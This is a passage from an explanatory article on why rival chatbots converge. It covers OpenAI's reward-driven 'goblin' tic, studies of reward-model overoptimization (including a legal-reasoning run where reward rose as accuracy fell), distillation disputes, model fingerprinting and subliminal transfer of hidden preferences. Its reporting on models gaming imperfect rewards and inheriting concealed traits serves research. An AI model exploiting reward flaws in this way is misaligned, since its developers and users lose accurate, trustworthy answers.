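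The last column shows what happens if the two companies' raters share a single taste that matches the first model's ranking. The first model goes through the same powers as before, and the second receives the same familiarity bonuses, added to its own starting probabilities. After one round, the second model names oak and maple equally often, and after that it names oak more often. A shared preference can thus create a common favourite that the models didn't start with, which is how this explanation differs from accumulated optimization.

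Both situations seem to occur. Parikh's base models already ranked the chatbots' favourite first in most categories, so narrowing alone would often increase agreement. He also found that chatbots that avoid the top answer mostly choose the same runner-up, which suggests that their rankings often match below first place too.

The base version of Llama favoured the river as a metaphor for time, while the base versions of Olmo and Qwen favoured the thief. Narrowing alone should have strengthened these preferences and driven Llama further from the other two. If Olmo's later checkpoints favour the river, as the few published samples suggest, shared training examples or shared preferences are a more likely cause than narrowing.

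### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also make a rare habit common, because the exponential factor multiplies the habit's existing probability. Suppose a phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, and answers containing it get an extra reward of 2β. One round of training raises its share to about 0.7%. Three rounds, each starting from the result of the last, raise it to 29%.

OpenAI has described a case like this in its own models. With GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed an even bigger increase after GPT-5.4 came out and looked for the cause.

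Responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all its responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, but that didn't fully explain the mentions.

OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

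The habit then spread to GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's SFT data, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and developers use its answers as training examples for SFT. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and it also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly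 relevant.

The link between the reward and the tic is fairly convincing, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and could follow the change during training. The evidence that GPT-5.5 inherited the tic through its SFT data is more circumstantial. OpenAI doesn't report training the model with and without the creature examples, and the tic could have come from other data or rewards. The account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check the rewards or the training data.

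Typicality bias is an unlikely cause here, since goblins are not a familiar part of technical advice. The case shows that a reward can have an unintended bias, and that a model can keep the resulting habit after the product feature that led to it is gone. It doesn't explain why rival chatbots resemble each other, because only OpenAI used this reward, which by itself would have made its models less like other companies' models.

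## Do people want what the models converge on?

OpenAI didn't want its models to talk about goblins, so that habit clearly came from a fault in the reward. Habits that many companies' chatbots share are harder to judge. If people prefer the common answers, training has worked as intended, and shared preferences could explain the similarity. If reward models give those answers high scores but people don't prefer them, the scores no longer predict human approval as they are supposed to, which is overoptimization. The evidence suggests that both happen, depending on the habit. It is also possible that every user gets the answer they prefer but users as a group are worse off.

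### When higher scores stop helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much developers can optimize for a reward model's score before the score becomes misleading. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimized a chatbot for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored the results.

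They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. Both times the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2.5 and lose all its improvement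 by *d* = 5.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

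If the proxy had differed from the gold model only by ordinary random noise, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy's but never fallen. The fall therefore suggests systematic errors or unusually extreme noise. But the experiment compares one model's scores with another's, so it can't show when people would have stopped liking the answers.

### Does it still happen?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results from DPO and similar methods fit the same formula as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The effect remained after correcting for length.

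Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows. Once *K* passes roughly ln *M*, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. Collecting more ratings raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

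The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and ln *M* explained 99.0%, while growth proportional to *M* explained only 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot, and they have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

Repeated rounds of training need not make overoptimization worse, at least when developers keep updating the reward model. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

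*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run on legal reasoning in which the score rose while accuracy fell sharply. Of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The reward seems to have been a poor guide from the start, so the run is not a clear case of pushing a good reward too far. The reward had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, and accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

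These experiments show that developers can still overoptimize, but not whether commercial chatbots are past the peak. Researchers can look for signs of overoptimization by checking whether reward models score the chatbots' habits more highly than people do.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five habits: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, they had a language model write two answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the habit but otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

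The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, but the habits differed greatly.

- *Lists*: the reward models strongly favoured them, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- *Jargon and vagueness*: the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, so tossing a coin would have matched people better.
- *Flattery*: people chose the flattering version about half the time, while the language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, though often for different pairs.

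The chatbots' frequent use of lists therefore seems to reflect a preference that people share, whereas their jargon looks more like overoptimization. The jargon may have started with a slight human preference. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models apparently learned to favor jargon much more strongly than the raters did. All four learned from the same preference data, so companies that share such data could end up rewarding the same unwanted habits.

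The rewritten answers exaggerate each habit, which may have put people off. One example of flattery opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People may dislike that kind of flattery and still enjoy being agreed with. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Length is the hardest habit to classify. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. But they sometimes prefer shorter ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled a test set from real votes in which people chose the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. According to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution*, RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the ratings.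 People evidently want some of the extra length, though, because two methods of removing the preference made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### Do raters like the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether raters could be responsible for the overuse of words like "underscore". They first had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model continue the same medical abstracts. The assistant used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model. They then generated many versions of 30 abstracts and paired versions containing many of the words the assistant overused with versions of similar length containing few, leaving out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, mostly in Africa,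 to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies. Of these, 213 passed the attention and speed checks.

These raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave many of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, but it compares the rate with zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

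Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no overall preference among raters in India. But when an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% preferred the version without the overused words. In the newer study, raters also chose the version with the overused words less often (46.6%) if it contained "nuanced". Both results suggest that people come to dislike a word once they notice it, although Juzek and Ward identified the pattern for "nuanced" only after seeing the data.

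Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect on what a model writes. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If people prefer one answer 52.4% of the time, its score is higher by ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1, which is enough for that answer to dominate if the KL penalty is weak. But a slight preference for "underscore" in one abstract doesn't show that raters want it in every abstract.

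### Answers that people rate equally

The open-ended prompts in the Artificial Hivemind study come closer to the question, because they have many acceptable answers. For 50 of the prompts, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers and 25 people compare each of ten pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgements. Preference datasets typically have only a few ratings per answer, too few to distinguish an answer that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. In this study, people often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

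Jiang and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 language models. The scores from the 56 language models were based on the probability each model assigned to an answer. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Suppose reward model scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings across all answers. If we keep only answers whose ratings vary half as much, the correlation falls to 0.35, even though the scoring is no worse. Answers that divide people tend to have middling average ratings, which would narrow the range of their ratings. The lower correlations therefore don't prove that reward models are especially bad at judging such answers.

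When people rate two answers equally, however, a reward model will still usually score one higher, and training will favour it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how accurately the reward scores the best answers. Reward models seem least reliable at distinguishing between several good answers. The correlations can't show whether different companies' reward models favour the same answer in each pair, which would make their chatbots more alike.

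Training with an accurate reward model can also nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, the difference in reward is ln(60/40), or 0.41. With a penalty weight of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal model reproduces the 60–40 split. With a weight of 0.1, it gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the other answer rarely get it.

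Researchers could test convergence more directly by using the same ratings to check whether people rate the models' most common answer to a prompt above the rarer ones. If the ratings are equal, neither approval nor quality would explain why the common answer dominates.

### Does training mostly remove bad answers?

Some of the lost variety was not worth having. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose counting only variety among answers of sufficient quality. They gave older Llama and Tülu models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and treated two programs as the same if they always returned the same results. In its simplest form, the measure is the number of different valid programs divided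 by the number of attempts.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. If a preference-trained model also writes 32 programs, and 28 work but fall into 14 different kinds, it scores 14/32, or 0.44, although half its working programs are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimization produced more variety overall than base models or models with only SFT, because more of their programs worked. But among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than models with only SFT. Someone who needs many different working programs is still better off with the preference-trained model, but its training has removed good alternatives as well as bad ones. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that more than half of the loss of variety in mathematics remained when they compared only correct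 answers.

The results for creative writing are less convincing. Here the measure multiplies the quality scores of two stories by the distance between them. Two stories with quality 0.5 and a distance of 0.6 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15. Two with quality 0.9 and a distance of 0.3 score higher, at 0.24, even though they are twice as close. The preference-trained models scored higher on this measure, but their stories were less varied before the adjustment for quality. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the quality scores, and its scores may reflect the same preferences that training instilled in the models it was judging.

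The defence works best where the original model often fails. It hardly applies to naming a tree or choosing a metaphor for time, where many rare answers are as good as the common one. It also weakens as models improve, because fewer bad answers are left to remove.

### Good for each, worse for all

People may prefer a chatbot's answer to the alternatives. Juzek and Ward cite research by Young and colleagues on peer support, in which young people tended to prefer AI-generated responses to human ones. But people usually judge one or two answers at a time, and some drawbacks appear only when many people receive the same answer.

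Suppose ten research groups are looking for a treatment for the same disease, and each asks a chatbot what to try. Approach A has a 30% chance of working, and nine alternatives have a 25% chance each. An approach works for every group that tries it or for none, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. Each group would rather hear about A, so a perfectly accurate reward model scores A highest and the chatbot recommends it to everyone.

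| Groups trying A | Groups each trying a different alternative | Chance that at least one group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30% |
| 9 | 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 9 | 95% |

The first group to switch lowers its own chance of success by five percentage points but raises the chance that at least one group finds a treatment from 30% to 48%. A group that cares only about its own success has no reason to switch, and a rater comparing two recommendations wouldn't see the problem. The reward matches what each user wants, so this isn't overoptimization as Gao and colleagues define it. A second company's chatbot wouldn't help if it also recommended A.

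In the example, variety leaves whoever gives up the best approach worse off. When several answers are equally good, people can choose different ones without that loss. Uniformity can also be useful, as when everyone needs the same correct medical advice or programmers want to read each other's code.

There is some evidence that writing with language models can reduce variety across people's work. Shypula and colleagues cite a study by Padmakumar and He, in which people's essays were less varied when written with an RLHF-trained model than with a base model. Jiang and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI increased individual creativity but reduced the variety of the work as a whole.

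Collecting more ratings of single answers can't correct this convergence, because the reward would have to depend on what other users receive. ReDiPO does something similar for one model by favouring an answer that differs from the others to the same prompt, but it doesn't account for rival chatbots' answers.

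## How do one model's habits reach later models and other developers?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than the model before it, although it never had the personality whose training reward had encouraged those mentions. Habits like this can reach a new model in two main ways. Its developer can train it on another model's answers or judgements, or on public text that earlier chatbots helped to write. Public text can spread habits between developers that have no contact with each other. Chatbots are also changing how people write, which complicates comparisons between models and people.

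### Learning from a teacher

Distillation usually takes four steps.

1. The developer collects prompts from people, from users' conversations or from another model.
2. A *teacher* model answers each prompt, sometimes writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards answers that fail a check, for example because the code doesn't run or the text names the teacher.
4. A *student* model trains on the remaining answers through supervised fine-tuning.

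Training makes each of the teacher's answers more probable for the student. If *T*(*y*) is the teacher's probability of giving answer *y* and *S*(*y*) is the student's, it minimizes

−Σ *T*(*y*) ln *S*(*y*) = −Σ *T*(*y*) ln *T*(*y*) + Σ *T*(*y*) ln [*T*(*y*) / *S*(*y*)]

The student's cross-entropy loss is the teacher's entropy, −Σ *T*(*y*) ln *T*(*y*), plus the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. The student can't change the entropy, so training can only reduce the divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions match. With enough unfiltered examples, a student whose teacher says "oak" 95% of the time will do the same.

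A student model with several teachers learns their average. If one teacher always names gouda when asked for a cheese and another always names cheddar, a student trained equally on both will name each half the time. Its answers will vary more than either teacher's, but it will also agree with each teacher half the time, even though the teachers never agree with each other. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers to preserve variety. If those teachers belong to rival companies, following this advice could make a model less repetitive but also more like its rivals.

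A model can also pass on its preferences as a judge, without supplying any text. The student writes several answers, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If a student names maple 60% of the time and oak 40%, a judge that scores oak 0.2 higher than maple could raise oak's share to 83% when the KL penalty weight is 0.1.

A judge can only reward answers the student already gives, whereas a teacher can supply new ones. Fortier and colleagues' model learned to call time a sandwich from only five to seven examples. But a judge's influence is harder to trace, because the student's training data may not contain any sentences the judge wrote.

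### Who trained on whose models?

Some developers disclose which models' outputs they trained on, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, but most cases involving leading commercial models are allegations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

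| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

A developer can use a rival's model as a judge. Anthropic says, for example, that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

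Anthropic attributes the accounts to the three companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying logs, and Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls on chips, which would hurt the companies it accuses. Even if every detail is right, records of who used Claude don't show which answers were used to train which model.

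OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and had found new ways to hide it. Mahmood, a think-tank witness before the same committee that April, testified that Google and xAI had made such accusations too. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios also criticized foreign distillation campaigns in a memo.

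DeepSeek had addressed part of the question earlier, in a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. Its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained the underlying base model on OpenAI's outputs. They added that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. These statements don't address the 2026 accusations, which concern later events and other stages of training.

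Some developers allow distillation and others restrict it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, whereas DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation. Meta's early Llama licences barred developers from using outputs to improve other companies' models, but the Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Fortune (2026) therefore raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

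These cases could explain only part of the convergence. Nearly all the accusations are about Chinese companies copying American ones, so they don't explain why OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models resemble each other. The alleged campaigns also focused on coding and tool use, and few of the answers they collected would have named a tree or a cheese. Those answers could still have passed on habits of style, since the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the setting in which training had rewarded it.

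### Wrong names and family trees

Outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, so they look in a model's output for habits it may have learned from another model. The most obvious sign is a model that identifies itself as another company's. For example, after its release in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT.

When another developer's model calls itself ChatGPT, that is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because people have posted many ChatGPT conversations online and a model trained on those pages can pick up the name. A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. The Olmo 3 team removed training examples that mentioned other developers, and a company that wanted to hide its use of another model could do the same.

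Overused phrases are harder to remove completely. *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) describes how Sam Paech, one of the researchers behind *Antislop*, used them to build family trees of models. His software has each model write fiction and lists the phrases the model overuses. A bioinformatics program then arranges the models in a tree by how similar their lists are, much as biologists group species by shared traits.

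In the resulting tree, DeepSeek's updated R1 model of May 2025 was close to Google's Gemini models, whereas earlier DeepSeek models had been closer to OpenAI's. *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* infers that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's for its synthetic data.

That is plausible, but a tree-building program will produce a tree whether or not the models descend from each other. A tree also can't properly show a model with several teachers, because each branch has only one parent. Two models could share phrases because they learned from the same third model or the same web pages. A developer can also remove the shared phrases that serve as evidence. Paech and colleagues report a fine-tuning method that cuts overused patterns by 90% without reducing writing quality.

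### Fingerprints from single words

One-word answers give a cleaner measurement than fiction. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, a colour or a city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each prompt 30 times. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

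Bruckner compared models by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*), it is

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A model that always outputs 42 has a divergence of 0.31 from one that outputs 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Unlike the KL divergence, it is always finite and doesn't depend on the order of the two models.

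Bruckner averaged the divergence over all the prompts and found each model's nearest neighbour. The neighbour belonged to the same family for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Most of these matches are between successive versions of the same developer's models, so they show that habits persist within a family, not that they spread between companies. Some distances between individual models are more informative about links between companies.

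| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers (median) | 0.140 |
| Writer's Palmyra X5 and a Qwen3 model | 0.141 |
| The same model from two hosting companies (median) | 0.227 |
| Cogito v2.1 and the nearest DeepSeek model | 0.268 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, built on Llama 3.3, and a Qwen model | 0.303 |
| GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft | 0.392 |
| Two different models (median) | 0.463 |

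Cogito's developers built it on a DeepSeek base model, and its fingerprint reflects this. Writer presents Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Palmyra's answers differ from Qwen's no more than two samples from one model differ from each other. Shared web text can't easily explain a match this close. But Bruckner calls it a statistical anomaly rather than proof of fraud, and the test can't show whether the cause is shared weights, distillation or something in how the host serves the model.

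A model's fingerprint can be misleading. Nvidia's model descends from Llama, but its answers are closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy later training can overwrite the signs of ancestry. Even the same model can look quite different when another company hosts it, as the two copies of GPT-4 do.

Comparing different habits can also give different answers about which models are related. In the test by Desai and colleagues, detectors attributed almost all of GLM-5.3's prose to Claude, but in Bruckner's data, 10 of the 12 GLM models were closest to another GLM model. A model might learn its prose style from one source and its favourite words from another, or the detectors might attribute text to Claude too often.

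### What the census can and can't detect

Parikh tested whether related models gave similar answers in his one-word census, adjusting for how often each model avoids the usual answers. Two models that both avoid "oak" are more likely to match on a rarer tree, even if neither has influenced the other.

He compared all 5,460 pairs of models in three ways. A simple test for shared rare answers flagged 259 pairs. A second test, which accounted for how often each model avoids the most common answer, flagged 515, and pairs from the same family, such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, were the most prominent. No pair stood out in the third test, which also accounted for how far each model strays from the common answers when it avoids them.

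Parikh treats this as a limit of the test, since two models rarely share enough unusual answers in 96 categories for the overlap to be distinguishable from chance. Pooling the models by family gave a clearer result. For 56 of the 93 models, the nearest neighbour was from the same family, which is about six standard deviations more than expected by chance.

Related models share particular rare answers, but the census can't show whether Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, learned from Claude. Even a clear resemblance between two models would not establish which copied the other, whether either company intended it, or whether both learned from the same source. The resemblance would be stronger evidence of copying if there were also independent support, such as account records that match a training schedule or an oddity deliberately planted in one model that turns up in the other.

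Researchers with access to models' weights can compare their internal predictions as well as their answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) feeds a fixed set of text fragments to each model, lists the 20 most probable next tokens at four depths inside the network, and compares the lists between models. The method involves no sampling, so temperature settings can't affect it. But it can't settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Chinese companies, because outsiders have no access to Claude's weights.

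### Habits hidden in numbers

Ordinary distillation passes on habits that are detectable in the teacher's text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on a preference through text unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat more often than it did before training.

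Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the starting model's outputs on a training prompt respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between that step and Δ is

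Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers. If the student starts from different weights, changes in those weights affect its outputs differently, and the overlap may be positive or negative. The argument covers only very small steps by teachers whose weights have changed, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular preference will pass to the student.

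Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when the starting models matched. They used LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its *rank*. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect faded at much higher or lower ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

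The instructions that accompanied the prompts also affected the result. One student trained with Qwen's standard instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. They couldn't examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

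Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for similarity between rival companies' models because those models mostly start from different weights. It could matter more when a company distils one version of a model into another, or when several developers build on the same open model. Even in those cases, training on a teacher's ordinary answers copies its habits far more directly.

### How rare answers disappear

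A company that never distils a rival's model may still train on that model's answers, because chatbot text is common on the web. Researchers who study the effects of this worry about *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' text get worse and lose the rare parts of the original data distribution.

Rare answers can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 1% of people would say "willow" when asked to name a tree, and a data set contains 200 people's answers. The probability that none of the answers is "willow" is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, a model that learned only from those answers would never name it.

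Now suppose each model reproduces the shares in its data exactly, and the next model trains only on 200 of its answers. Willow can drop out by chance in each generation, and it can't return once it is gone. After five generations it has disappeared in slightly more than half of all cases, and after ten in about 70%, even though no one has selected against it. Its average share across all cases stays at 1%, because it becomes more common in the cases where it survives.

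In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its previous generation. The model got worse at predicting real text, and its own text became more repetitive. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that model text is normally added to human text rather than replacing it. In their experiments with small language models, image models and others, adding each generation's output to the existing data avoided the collapse. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error if all the data accumulate.

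The willow example gives a similar result. Let *D* be the chance that two answers drawn from the data differ. When 200 new answers replace the old ones, the average *D* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/200 per generation, and eventually only one tree is left. When the new answers are added to the old ones, they make up only 1/*k* of the pool at generation *k*, and the factor is 1 − 1/(200*k*²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the average *D* never falls below 99.2% of its original value. Any willow answer already in the pool also stays there.

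### Accumulation doesn't stop selection

The reassuring result assumes that each model reproduces its data faithfully, apart from random error, but preference optimization can favour common answers. In the earlier example of four trees, the human shares were 0.4 for oak, 0.3 for maple, 0.2 for pine and 0.1 for willow. Suppose now that each model learns the shares in the pool, typicality bias squares its probabilities, and the model then adds a batch of answers as large as the original.

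After nine models, oak makes up 75% of the pool and willow 1.6%, even though the pool still contains every human answer. If each batch had replaced the last, the ninth model would have named almost only oak. Keeping human text greatly slows the narrowing but can't prevent it while models keep adding skewed text. Like the earlier example, this one rests on very simple assumptions.

Later studies examined conditions between full replacement and full accumulation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let human and model text accumulate but trained each new model on a fixed-size sample of it, since developers can't train on everything. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues used a stricter definition of collapse, under which more data stops improving a model. They found that collapse in this sense could happen even when only one example in a thousand was synthetic.

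Developers can also filter and select text, so none of these experiments shows what will happen to commercial models. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that rare words and expressions could disappear from many languages as later models train on earlier models' text, but it does not measure this loss.

Training on model-written text from the public web would make rival models more alike as well as more repetitive. Companies collect much the same web pages, so their models would lose the same rare answers. If each company trained only on its own model's text, chance would remove different rare answers from each model.

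Public chatbot text can't have created all the shared favourites. In Parikh's data, GPT-3.5 gave the census's most common answer 60% of the time, and most of its training text dates from before ChatGPT. It can't have learned those answers from later models, although later models may have learned some of them from GPT-3.5. Training on synthetic text also doesn't always narrow a model, since DeepSeek's v3.2 is unusually varied and its lineage includes training on such text.

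### People's writing is changing too

Even text that people publish under their own names now contains some of the models' habits. The best-known example is the rise of "delve" in scientific writing. A study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found a similar rise in words such as "showcasing", according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025).

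*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* looked for the same change in news. For each language, the study took the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most compared with people, and counted them in news text from 2020–2021, before ChatGPT's release, and from 2023–2024, after it. The words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average rise of 15.1% across all of them. Words that the model and people used about equally became 4.5% less common.

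The models' word preferences are similar across languages, and verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the languages studied. The study suggests that models may learn these preferences mainly from English and apply them in other languages. The preferences differ more between developers. In English, the ranking of overused words for GPT-4.1 mini correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Haiku but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini.

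Use of the words in news text rose 88.9% in Romanian and 25.5% in English but fell 33.2% in Persian. The mix of news sites in the data also changed over time, and the study could not correct for this. Word counts also cannot show whether journalists had adopted the words, edited their drafts with a chatbot or published a chatbot's text.

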